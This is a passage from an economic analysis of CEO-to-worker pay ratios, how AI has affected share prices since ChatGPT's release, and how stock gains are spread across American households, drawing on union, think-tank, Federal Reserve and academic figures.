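|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute | 350 largest by sales | Realized, average | Full-time US workers in the same industries | 325 |
| AFL-CIO | S&P 500, without Tesla | Granted, average | Companies' median employees | 312 |
| Anderson | 100 S&P 500 companies with the lowest median pay | Granted, average | Companies' median employees | 614 |
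| Fair Play Talks (Equilar) | 100 large companies | Granted, median | Companies' median employees | 341 |
| Chen and Yu (Equilar) | 500 largest by revenue | Granted, median | Companies' median employees | 219 |
| The Executive Brief (C-Suite Comp) | About 3,700 | Granted, median | Companies' median employees | 99 |

The 325 and 312 ratios measure different things, and their closeness is partly a coincidence. EPI's granted ratio for 2024 was 213, well below the AFL-CIO's 285 for that year. EPI's realized pay is higher than its granted pay, which raises its ratio, but its typical worker is better paid than many companies' median employee, which lowers the ratio by a roughly similar amount.

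The medians differ mostly because of company size, since CEOs of small listed companies earn far less. Averages are higher than medians because a few companies have extremely high ratios. Across C-Suite Comp's 3,700 companies, the average ratio is 216, more than twice the median.

Anderson's ratio of 614-to-1 is high because it covers only companies chosen for their low worker pay. It still describes real employers, including Ross Stores and Dollar Tree, whose workers are nearly all American. Since 2019, average CEO pay in the group has risen by 41.4 percent and average median worker pay by 20.7 percent, while American prices rose by 25.9 percent. But the ratio fell in the latest year, from 632-to-1 for 2024 in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

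### The 21 percent rise and Elon Musk

Average CEO pay rose 21 percent in 2025, from $18.9 million to $22.8 million, according to a passage of the AFL-CIO report quoted by Common Dreams. The CEO-to-worker pay ratio rose 9.5 percent, from 285 to 312. News reports often mention the 21 percent figure, but St. Paul Union Advocate's *Gap between CEO, worker pay continues to widen, report shows* gives it as the increase in the ratio.

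Those figures leave out Musk. In 2025 Tesla gave him shares worth $158.3 billion on the day of the grant, 14 times the pay of all the other S&P 500 CEOs combined, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes*. The published averages imply that there were about 498 others, so in millions of dollars:

average with Musk = (498 × 22.8 + 158,300) ÷ 499 ≈ 340

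Average CEO pay therefore rises to $340.1 million and the average ratio to 5,387-to-1, although pay is unchanged for 498 of the 499 CEOs. One CEO accounts for 93 percent of the total, so the average does not represent typical CEO pay, and the AFL-CIO was right to report it separately.

Musk has not received most of this money and may never do so. To get the shares, he has to meet targets over ten years, including raising Tesla's market value by about 585 percent, to $8.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Estimates of what such awards are worth vary widely. Equilar's figure for the same year is $132.3 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The $26 billion difference between the two estimates is more than twice what all the other S&P 500 CEOs received. The realized measure excludes shares that have not vested.

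In the Associated Press's yearly survey, which uses Equilar's data, median CEO pay rose by nearly 6 percent in 2025, to $17.7 million. The survey covers 337 S&P 500 CEOs who have been in the job for at least two years, to exclude sign-on bonuses (WTOP, 2026). The median employee's pay rose by 4.7 percent, to $89,744 (WRTV, *Typical CEO pay climbs nearly 6% in 2025*). So pay at a typical large company rose slightly faster for the CEO than for employees that year, and a small number of CEOs gained far more.

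### The ratio since ChatGPT's release

The CEO-to-worker pay ratio climbed, but only after a steep fall. If AI had been the main force behind executive pay, the ratio should have climbed from the end of 2022 to record levels.

| Year | Economic Policy Institute, realized | AFL-CIO |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 408 | 324 |
| 2022 | 361 | 272 |
| 2023 | 276 | 268 |
| 2024 | 281 | 285 |
| 2025 | 325 | 312 |

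The AFL-CIO and EPI ratios both peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The AFL-CIO's latest ratio of 312 is below the 324 it published for 2021, although Canadian HR Reporter calls 312 the highest in the report's history. Average CEO pay did set a record in 2025. EPI's ratio for 2025 was also below the 380 it reached in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom.

Whether EPI's CEO-to-worker pay ratio has risen or fallen depends on the starting year. It fell by 10 percent from 2022 to 2025 but rose by 18 percent from 2023 to 2025. ChatGPT was released in 2022, which makes that year the natural baseline, but share prices had dropped that year and share-based pay was still falling in 2023.

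Revisions also account for part of the latest jump. EPI removes a company from past years of its database once the company stops being listed, and it projects the newest year in each edition from incomplete filings. An earlier edition, the Economic Policy Institute's *CEO pay declined in 2023*, put that year's ratio at 290-to-1, which was later revised to 276-to-1. EPI now says that average CEO pay rose 14 percent in 2025, to $27.9 million. That implies about $24.5 million for 2024, but the previous edition reported $23 million. Judging by the growth in pay, the ratio probably rose about 12 percent in 2025, rather than the 16 percent increase from 281-to-1 to 325-to-1.

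Equilar's medians show little trend. Chen and Yu report that from 2021 to 2025, median CEO pay at the 500 largest companies rose by 16.6 percent and median employee pay by 16.1 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 19 percent, so both fell slightly in real terms. In 2025 alone, median employee pay grew faster than median CEO pay, by 5.6 percent against 4.3 percent, yet the median ratio rose from 210 to 219. The likely reason is that the company with the median ratio is not the one with the median CEO pay or the median employee pay, so the three medians need not move together. Chen and Yu instead attribute the rise to the fact that a small percentage raise for a CEO is worth more dollars than a large one for an employee, but this cannot explain it, because a ratio falls whenever its denominator grows faster than its numerator.

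Among the 3,700 mostly small companies in the C-Suite Comp data, the median CEO-to-worker pay ratio rose each year, from 84 in 2022 to 99 in 2025. This is the best evidence that the pay gap has widened broadly since ChatGPT's release. But small companies use AI the least, so it is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Some boards now pay executives directly for AI results. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, gave its chief executive, Hock Tan, shares that depend on ambitious AI revenue targets, and his pay for 2025 came to $205.3 million. Fair Play Talks reports that the pay of the heads of the games company Electronic Arts, the medical and scientific equipment maker Danaher and the drug company Halozyme also depends on AI-related growth or transformation goals. Amit Batish of Equilar says many boards have begun adding such goals.

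Tying executive pay to an AI target doesn't show that AI increased that pay. A board that wants to give its CEO $20 million can make the award depend on AI revenue, total revenue or cuts in carbon emissions. Many boards added climate and social goals in the early 2020s. To tell whether AI goals raise pay, researchers would have to compare the size of awards at similar companies with and without those goals.

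The largest packages of 2025 mostly went to people outside the AI industry. After Musk, the best-paid S&P 500 chief executive was Shankh Mitra of Welltower, a real estate company that owns housing for older people. He received $821 million, which added about $1.6 million to the average for 498 CEOs. That average rose by $3.9 million. Without him, the 21 percent rise that the AFL-CIO reported would have been about 12 percent. The heads of Broadcom, Microsoft, AMD and Lumentum, which all sell chips, components or computing power for AI, received about $385 million combined.

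AI probably affects executive pay mainly through share prices, since CEOs hold so much of their pay in shares. When investors' enthusiasm for AI lifts the whole market, realized pay rises even at companies that have nothing to do with AI. The effect is delayed. In 2024 the S&P 500 rose by 23.5 percent after inflation but realized CEO pay rose by only 5.9 percent, partly because the shares that vested that year came from awards made several years earlier. If share prices hold up, realized pay should keep growing for a while even without another good year in the market.

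Company officers got large raises in the patent study by Kline and colleagues, which suggests that executives can gain a lot from a new technology. An equivalent study of AI would track officers' pay at companies that adopted it early and at similar companies that did not, after adjusting for overall stock market movements. Otherwise, the pay gains that executives everywhere got from rising share prices would be counted as effects of AI adoption.

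Pay data, including pay ratios, also exclude what executives gain on shares they already own. Musk became the first person worth a trillion dollars in June 2026 because SpaceX, in which he owns a large stake, went public, not because of his Tesla award. A founder's gain like this should be counted with shareholders' gains.

### Talent, power and luck

Economists have argued since the 1990s about why CEO pay grew so much. The answer would help show whether executives' gains from an AI boom would be a reward for running more valuable companies or money they can take because nobody stops them.

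The leading market explanation is Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, managers differ slightly in talent, and companies compete for the best ones. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th most talented CEO with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the top CEO earns more than five times as much as the 250th. A 0.016 percent gain is worth $160,000 to a company valued at $1 billion but $160 million to one valued at $1 trillion, so the biggest companies outbid the others for the best managers.

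In its main version, the model gives a simple formula:

CEO pay = constant × (value of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (value of the CEO's own company)^(1/3)

CEO pay doubles if every company doubles in value, but if only one company does, its CEO's pay rises by just 26 percent because rivals' offers have not changed. An AI boom that raised the value of the whole market should therefore raise CEO pay everywhere, while one that benefited only a few companies should raise it modestly, even at those companies.

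The theory that CEO pay follows company size fits the long-run figures well from the late 1970s onward. Gabaix and Landier found that CEO pay and the value of large companies both grew about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In EPI's data, realized CEO pay grew by 1,094 percent from 1978 to 2024 after inflation, and the S&P 500 by 1,267 percent. The theory fits earlier decades badly. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found in *Executive Compensation* (2010) that companies grew a great deal in the thirty years after the Second World War while executive pay barely responded.

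Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried gave the main rival explanation in *Pay Without Performance* (2004), arguing that directors agree to higher pay than a competitive market would require because they owe their seats partly to the CEO, spend other people's money and have little to gain from opposing the CEO. EPI takes this side, and its main evidence is that CEO pay has outpaced that of other very high earners. CEOs of large companies earned on average 2.6 times as much as the top 0.1 percent of wage earners between 1965 and 1978, and 7.5 times as much in 2023. EPI says that other top earners should have kept up if a general rise in the price of talent explained CEO pay, as the economist Steven Kaplan has argued.

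The comparison is a good argument against Kaplan but a weaker one against Gabaix and Landier, whose model predicts that pay for people who run giant companies will grow faster than pay for surgeons and lawyers. The multiple went from 2.4 in 1989 to 8.9 in 2000 and has not risen since, so CEOs gained their advantage long before generative AI. EPI also concludes that paying CEOs less would not reduce economic output, but the ratio alone can't establish that.

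Studies of whether CEOs are paid for luck test the two explanations more directly. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked at oil companies, whose profits rise and fall with an oil price that no American CEO controls. CEOs' pay rose as much for a dollar of profit that came from the oil price as for any other dollar of profit. Boards that included a large shareholder, who has a strong reason to watch the company's money, rewarded luck less. This pattern is what weak boards would produce. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn later found that executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad luck, although a 2020 study by Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen found no such asymmetry.

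One defense of paying for luck is that a board may have to raise pay to keep its CEO. When oil is expensive, for example, every oil company is richer and can offer a rival's CEO more. But this does not explain why boards with a large shareholder pay less for luck. On balance, company size seems to explain much of the growth in CEO pay since 1980, and weak boards seem to explain why so little of it depends on what the CEO did.

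AI may affect the whole market the way the oil price affected those companies. A CEO whose shares rise with general enthusiasm for AI profits even if they have done nothing with AI. Boards could prevent this by paying only for results that beat competitors', but an ordinary grant of shares also rewards CEOs for gains shared across the market.

Musk's award may also raise other CEOs' pay. Fred Redmond, the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, told Reuters that boards use it as a reference, and Kerber reports that labor officials see a growing number of very large awards modeled on it. Critics of boards would expect such copying, but it can also spread through a competitive market. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as their competitors, the pay of all CEOs doubles.

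### CEO pay beside profits

CEO pay is small compared with corporate profits. The 498 S&P 500 chief executives other than Musk received about $11.4 billion in total in 2025. Baker's figures on the profit share imply that American corporations now make around $4 trillion a year after tax, so these CEOs' pay equals less than 0.3 percent of corporate profits. Even if the S&P 500 companies earned only half of those profits, their CEOs' pay would be under 0.6 percent of what they earned.

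Walmart paid its chief executive, Doug McMillon, $29.2 million in 2025, or about $14 for each of its 2.1 million employees. In the same year it spent $8.1 billion buying back its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. Anderson calculates that this would have paid for a bonus of $3,851 per employee. The 100 low-wage companies she studied together spent $108.6 billion on buybacks, about 62 times what they paid their CEOs. Owners therefore receive far more than executives do. Ending buybacks would not necessarily raise wages, since companies could pay dividends instead.

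Executive pay is a larger share of profits when the count includes more than the heads of the 500 biggest companies. Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein estimated in *The Growth of Executive Pay* (2005) that the five best-paid executives at each listed company together received about 10 percent of the companies' total earnings in 2001–2003, up from 5 percent a decade before. However, profits were unusually low in those years, and the estimate includes many small companies, where executive pay takes up more of the profit.

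Cutting CEO pay would do little directly for ordinary workers. The indirect effects of CEO pay could be larger, because a CEO whose wealth is mostly in company shares has a personal reason to prefer a higher share price to higher wages. The pay ratio does not measure those effects.

### Proposed changes to the disclosure rules

Executive pay and pay ratios may soon be harder to track. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed lighter disclosure rules for about 81 percent of listed companies, according to LexBlog. These companies are small, and the rest account for about 93.5 percent of the market by value. The items the smaller companies could omit include the pay ratio and the table of options exercised and shares vested, which is the source for realized pay, according to CAP's *SEC Proposes Significant Reduction in Disclosure Requirements for Many Public Companies* (2026). Data series that cover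 the S&P 500 would continue, but one that covers 3,700 companies would lose most of its data.

A second proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) of November 13, would affect the largest companies as well. It would simplify the pay ratio rules, cut the number of pay tables and concentrate disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, supports it. In *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026), Mike Flood, a senior vice president, argues that the present rules have become so complex that investors often can't get a clear picture. His complaint has some merit, because a single filing can value the same executive's shares in several ways.

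Neither proposal is final. If the SEC adopts the November rules in 2027, companies with a calendar financial year would first have to use them in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Large companies now generally have to report the pay of five executives, which is why the Senate committee staff could cite $34.3 million for the former head of Amazon's cloud business. Under rules that concentrate on two executives, outsiders might no longer learn what the people who run a company's AI business earn.

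## Share prices since 2022 and who owns the shares

A rising stock market raises the pay of executives who receive shares. President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent argue that it also benefits ordinary Americans through their pensions and retirement accounts. This argument justifies how AI's gains have been divided only if AI raised share prices, higher prices make people better off, and enough people own enough shares.

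### How much of the rise is due to AI

The S&P 500 closed at 4,080 on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early October 2026 it was above 7,800, a gain of about 92 percent before dividends. After the fall that November, it was still about three-quarters above its 2022 close.

Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75 percent of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT's release. The index had risen by about 63 percent by then, so AI-related companies contributed roughly 47 percentage points and all the others 16.

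AI-related companies also make money in other ways. Meta, which owns Facebook, lost 64 percent of its market value in 2022. Its share price nearly tripled in 2023, but largely because advertising recovered and the company cut costs, so not all of that rise should be counted as a gain from AI.

Share prices also rose in countries with few AI companies. From ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, Germany's DAX index gained 70 percent and the S&P 500 gained 75 percent, both including dividends. A few German companies, such as Siemens Energy, sell equipment that data centers need, but most of the DAX has little to do with AI. Inflation was falling in both countries, and both markets were recovering from a bad 2022. American shares would probably have risen a good deal without AI, so 75 percent looks more like an upper limit on AI's contribution than a central estimate.

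### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

Economists can isolate AI's effect on share prices better over a few days than over four years, because fewer other things happen in that time. In an event study, they compare how different companies' share prices move just after a piece of news.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, did this for ChatGPT's release. They had a language model judge which of 19,265 work tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT. They then used millions of online professional profiles to estimate how much of each listed company's work consisted of such tasks, and sorted the companies into five groups.

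Over the next two weeks, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5 percent in total. The gap remained when the researchers compared companies within the same industry and when they left out technology companies, so it did not come from selling AI. It was larger for companies with a lot of their own data. Rivals cannot easily copy such data, which may be why investors did not expect competition to erase the whole gain.

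Eisfeldt and colleagues also found that by the autumn of 2023, job postings had fallen by 8 percent and hourly wages by 0.6 percent in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. Postings fell most where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, as with proofreaders, and this kind of exposure also had a 75 percent larger effect on share prices. The researchers conclude that owners gained more than workers.

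This is good evidence of what investors expected, but the 5 percent is only the difference between two groups of companies. The S&P 500 fell by about 2 percent between the close on November 30 and December 14, so the exposed companies may simply have lost less. On the day of ChatGPT's release, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signaled smaller interest rate increases, and the index jumped 3 percent. The researchers adjusted for how closely each company's shares usually follow the market, which should remove most of the effect of that jump, but perhaps not all.

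Italy offered a test of the effect of losing access to ChatGPT when its privacy regulator had the service blocked for about four weeks in April 2023. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9 percent less during the ban than shares in the least exposed ones. The direction of the effect fits the American result, but its size is hard to believe for a short ban that employees could easily get around. This suggests that such comparisons also pick up differences unrelated to AI.

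Owners may gain when AI does their company's work, but some have lost money because AI could replace what their company sells. The homework-help company Chegg lost almost half its market value in one day in May 2023, after its chief executive said ChatGPT was slowing its growth. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell by about 16 percent in a day in February 2026 after Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

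### Share prices after AI layoffs

Share prices have sometimes risen when companies announced AI layoffs, as we would expect if investors thought that replacing workers with AI made companies more valuable. The payments company Block said in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, because AI let smaller teams do more. Its shares rose by more than 15 percent the next day. However, Block published its quarterly results at the same time, and investors may have been reacting partly to those.

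Goldman Sachs analysts found in late 2025 that shares of companies that had recently announced layoffs fell by about 2 percent on average, even when the company gave a reassuring reason such as automation. Investors apparently suspected that weak sales were the real reason. This supports the view that employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. The price falls also suggest that shareholders do not always profit when a company blames AI for job cuts.

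Neither result shows how AI layoffs affect shareholders in the long run. Investors learn from a layoff announcement both that the company will spend less on wages and that it thinks it needs to. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to compare companies with similar sales and profit forecasts, only some of which cut jobs because of AI.

### What a higher share price measures

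A share is worth what investors expect it to pay out in the future, reduced because money later is worth less than money now and because the payments are uncertain. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require to accept that wait and that risk. If payouts grow at a steady rate forever, then:

share price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A share that will pay a $5 dividend next year, growing 3 percent a year after that, is worth $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $100 at a discount rate of 8 percent. The table shows three ways its price could rise to $125.

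| What changes | Next year's payout | Growth | Discount rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.00 | 3% | 8% | $100 |
| Investors expect faster growth | $5.00 | 4% | 8% | $125 |
| Income moves from wages to profits | $6.25 | 3% | 8% | $125 |
| Investors accept a lower return | $5.00 | 3% | 7% | $125 |

In arguing that the stock market "lives in the future", Bessent assumes that investors expect faster growth, which could eventually benefit workers too. But share prices would rise by the same amount if companies produced no more but paid their workers less, or if investors became less cautious.

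Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson tried to separate these causes in *How the Wealth Was Won* (2025). They built a model in which the value of American companies depends on the size of the economy, the share of output that goes to shareholders, interest rates and the reward investors demand for taking risks. They used it to estimate how much each factor contributed to the rise in share values from 1989 to 2017, adjusted for inflation and population.

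| Cause | Part of the rise in share values, 1989–2017 |
|---|---|
| Income shifted to shareholders, mainly from workers | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Smaller reward for risk | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |

Between 1952 and 1988, by contrast, economic growth accounted for more than the whole rise in share values, because the other causes together lowered them. The estimates depend on how long investors expected the shift of income to last, because a temporary rise in profits adds little to a share's value. An earlier draft attributed 54 percent to the shift instead of 40 percent, but in every version the shift contributed more than growth did.

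The study ends before generative AI, but a rough calculation gives a similar result for the latest part of the boom. In Baker's figures, after-tax profits rose from 10.7 percent of GDP at the end of 2024 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If investors had paid the same price per dollar of profit and the economy had not grown at all, that alone would have raised share values by 14 percent. GDP grew by about 10 percent before inflation, and the S&P 500 rose by 33 percent to early October:

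1.14 (profit share) × 1.10 (GDP) × 1.06 (price per dollar of profit) ≈ 1.33

The rising profit share therefore accounts for nearly half of the increase, and economic growth for about a third. These figures are approximate because Baker's profits include those of unlisted companies. They also do not show that AI caused the profit share to rise, since higher prices and costly oil raised profits too.

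Lower interest rates cannot explain much of the rise since 2022. The Chicago economist Eric Zwick said in October that high rates had slowed the housing market (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026). AI news itself may affect long-term rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had expected AI to make everyone much richer, yields should have risen, because people who expect higher incomes have less reason to save. So bond investors did not seem to expect a boom in living standards.

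### Buyers, sellers and paper gains

When share prices rise without any change in expected profits, the gains go to people who sell. Someone who retires and sells shares at $125 instead of $100 can spend more, while a 30-year-old who puts $500 a month into a retirement fund gets four shares instead of five. *Asset-Price Redistribution* (2025), by Andreas Fagereng, Matthieu Gomez and colleagues, measured this effect using records of every Norwegian household's financial transactions from 1994 to 2019. It found that higher prices had moved resources from the young to the old and from the poor to the wealthy. Young workers whose accounts have grown since 2022 may be worse off overall if they keep buying for another thirty years and profits don't grow as well.

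Shareholders can also lose their gains before they sell. According to the Federal Reserve's *Households; Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares; Asset, Level*, the value of American households' holdings fell 38 percent, from $10.3 trillion at the end of 1999 to $6.4 trillion three years later. It also fell 40 percent in 2008 and 21 percent in 2022.

The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* covers households in the richest tenth but not the richest 1 percent. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, their holdings did not return to their previous peak until 2006, even though people were buying more shares in the meantime.

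The fall in 2022 also makes the gains since then look larger. Households' holdings grew by $22.3 trillion, or 65 percent, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, but $9.1 trillion of that only made up for losses in 2022. Measured from the end of 2021, the increase was 30 percent.

### Who received the gains

By one estimate, Americans' shareholdings gained about $21 trillion between 2022 and early 2026, with 88 percent of the gain going to the richest tenth of households and 1 percent to the bottom half. This estimate can be checked against the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which divide national totals among wealth groups every quarter, using a detailed survey of family finances that the Fed conducts every three years.

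Households' shares and mutual funds were worth $34.2 trillion at the end of 2022 and about $55.2 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, a gain of about $21 trillion. The 2026 total is double the holdings of the richest 1 percent, who owned $27.6 trillion, or half of the total, according to a Motley Fool article republished by the radio station KBEW 98 Country. The table divides the gain using the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* and related series. Dollars per household are based on the Federal Reserve's count of roughly 136.8 million households.

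| Households by wealth | End of 2022 | Early 2026 | Gain | Part of total gain | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $16.7 trillion | $27.6 trillion | $10.9 trillion | 52% | $8 million |
| Next 9% | $12.6 trillion | $20.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion | 38% | $650,000 |
| Next 40% | $4.2 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 10% | $40,000 |
| Bottom half | no comparable figure | $0.3 trillion | at most $0.3 trillion | at most 1.5% | at most $4,600 |

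The estimate remains sound, with the richest tenth receiving between 88 and 90 percent of the gain. The bottom half's gain is uncertain because the Federal Reserve revised its estimate of that group's holdings. In June 2026, it reported that the bottom half owned 1.1 percent of the total in the first quarter, or about $600 billion. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* put the same holdings at $314 billion. If the revised figure is right, the group could not have gained much more than that, even if it had owned nothing in 2022.

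Shareholders gained even more in the next quarter. Household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, of which $10.7 trillion came from shares owned directly or through funds (Megaw 2026, *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*). In the narrower series, the bottom half's holdings grew by $60 billion, or about $900 per household, while those of the 9 percent just below the richest 1 percent grew by $3.45 trillion, or about $280,000 per household.

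These gains are unequal because share ownership was already unequal before the AI boom. Between 2022 and early 2026, shareholdings grew by about 65 percent for the richest 1 percent, 64 percent for the next 9 percent and 51 percent for the next 40 percent. The richest 1 percent owned 48.9 percent of the total at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, and 50.9 percent in mid-2026, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). That is less than the 52.4 percent they owned in 2019.

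Total household wealth has nevertheless become more concentrated, because shares have gained more value than houses, the main asset of most middle-class families. The richest 1 percent's share of household wealth rose from 29.3 percent in the third quarter of 2022 to 32.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026).

Duprey points out that the Federal Reserve's figures include shares in private companies, which belong mostly to rich families, so ownership of listed shares is probably somewhat less concentrated. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed's method assumes every group owns the same mix of shares, so it cannot show whether the very richest own more AI stocks. The groups' members also change. When a founder whose company goes public joins the richest 1 percent, someone else drops out, so $8 million is not what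 a fixed set of households gained.

### Wide but shallow ownership

Most American families own some shares. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58 percent did, including through retirement accounts and mutual funds. That was a record, and well above the rate in Britain, France, Germany or Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* reports a similar rate of 62 percent in 2025.

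Both surveys count someone as an owner if anyone in the family owns shares. When the Philadelphia Fed asked adults in January 2025 whether they personally owned any, only 42.8 percent said yes (*Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market*). Direct ownership of individual companies' shares fell from 21 percent of families in 2022 to 19 percent in 2025, though these families' typical holding rose by 83 percent to $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

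How much families own matters more than how many own shares. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that among families in the bottom half who owned any shares in 2022, the typical holding was $12,600. A family that kept that amount in an S&P 500 fund from the end of 2022 would have gained about $11,000 by late November 2026, before dividends. That is a real benefit for a family with modest savings, and more than most workers have received from AI through their pay. But many families in the bottom half own no shares.

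### Retirement accounts and pensions

The table of gains leaves out shares in workplace retirement plans such as 401(k) accounts, where employees invest part of their pay and bear the gains and losses themselves. These accounts are spread much more widely than other shareholdings. The richest 1 percent own about 12 percent of the money in them, compared with half of the shares people hold in other ways. They have about $1.9 trillion in these accounts, according to figures in Osmonbekov, out of a total of about $16 trillion implied by the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th*.

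Counting the shares that retirement plans, pension funds and insurers hold for households changes the richest tenth's portion, but not by much. Axios reports that households owned $67.8 trillion of shares, directly and indirectly, at the end of 2025. Without the shares held through these institutions, the total was $56.5 trillion, or roughly $11 trillion less. The often-quoted figure of 87 percent for the richest tenth applies only to this smaller total. The next table shows how the richest tenth's portion of all shares depends on how much of the extra $11 trillion it owns.

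| Richest tenth's part of the extra $11 trillion | Its part of all shares |
|---|---|
| 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 81% |
| None | 73% |

The figure in the last row is impossible, since the richest 1 percent alone have $1.9 trillion in retirement accounts. The true figure is probably close to 80 percent.

Traditional pensions spread the gains from rising share prices less widely than their membership suggests. The richest 1 percent hold only 6.6 percent of the benefits these plans have promised, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* and *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. But those benefits depend on a formula based on salary and years of service. If a teacher has earned a pension of $40,000 a year and the fund's shares double in value, the pension is still $40,000. The government that runs the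 plan can contribute less, which benefits taxpayers, and the teacher's pension becomes safer if the fund was short of money.

### Employees who own shares in their company

About a fifth of private-sector employees own shares in the company they work for. Some have become rich from AI. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. That money, shared among a few thousand people, equals 0.03 percent of the $21 trillion gain.

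The broadest form of employee ownership in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan, a retirement plan that holds the employer's shares. These plans have around 15 million participants and hold close to $2 trillion, or about 3 percent of all household shareholdings. Most participants work for companies that have little to do with AI, and the estimates for retirement accounts already include the shares these plans hold.

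Stock pay does more to make some workers owners as well than to spread wealth. For example, an engineer with $5 million of Nvidia shares is an employee but also belongs to the richest tenth.

### When workers' lost pay raises share prices

Workers who own shares can still lose when share prices rise at the expense of pay. If 100 workers each lose $500 a year in wages and the $50,000 goes to profits instead, the shares gain $1 million in value, assuming investors pay twenty times yearly profit. Each worker's lost pay, valued the same way, is worth $10,000, so a worker whose shares gain less than that is worse off.

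If these 100 people own shares in the same proportions as American households do, then in the narrower series the richest person gains $509,000 and the next nine gain about $41,000 each. The next forty gain $2,850 each and the bottom fifty gain $120 each. Ninety of the 100 are worse off, although all of them own shares. Including retirement accounts does not change this. If the richest ten own 80 percent of the shares, the other ninety still gain only about $2,200 each on average.

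This supports Baker's argument for reversing the shift toward profits. It does not apply to share price rises that come from economic growth, which need not cost workers anything. So how much the AI boom benefits ordinary shareholders depends on where the extra profits come from.

### Spending out of stock wealth

People who own few shares can still benefit when shareholders spend their gains, because that spending creates demand for workers. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates that each extra dollar of AI stock wealth produces only about 1.6 cents of consumer spending. The calculation uses Federal Reserve estimates that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents:

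0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents ≈ 1.6 cents

The weights are the fractions of all shares owned by the richest tenth of households by wealth and by the other nine-tenths. If the richest tenth owned only a tenth of the shares, the same formula would give 6.8 cents. By this estimate, unequal ownership reduces the spending a stock boom could produce by about three-quarters.

The 1.6 cents is a calibration, not a measurement of what AI shareholders did. Bayraktar combines spending rates for income groups with shareholdings for wealth groups, but the richest tenth by wealth and the top fifth by income are different groups of people. A retired couple, for example, can have a large portfolio and a modest income.

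*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, gives a larger estimate of 3.2 cents in extra spending a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. It compares American counties where people owned many shares with counties where they owned few. When the market rose, employment and total pay grew faster in the counties with more shares, particularly in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants.

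If each dollar of gains raises annual spending by 1.6 cents, a gain of $21 trillion would add about $340 billion a year to consumer spending, or roughly 1.5 percent. At 3.2 cents, it would add twice as much. Some of that money becomes wages for waiters, builders and shop assistants. But with unemployment at 4 percent, businesses may struggle to find more workers, and part of the extra spending will raise prices, including for people who own no shares.

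## What households gain and pay as consumers

People who own no shares can still gain from AI as customers. Someone who fills in a tax form with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $40 has the finished form and $40 to spend on something else. Once they spend it, GDP is the same as before, because it counts only what people pay. Economists call this kind of gain consumer surplus, meaning what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

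GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. If AI saves a parent an hour of planning meals, that hour appears in neither wages nor profits. Similarly, a $20 subscription that becomes twice as useful still adds only $20 to GDP.

### Nordhaus's 2 percent

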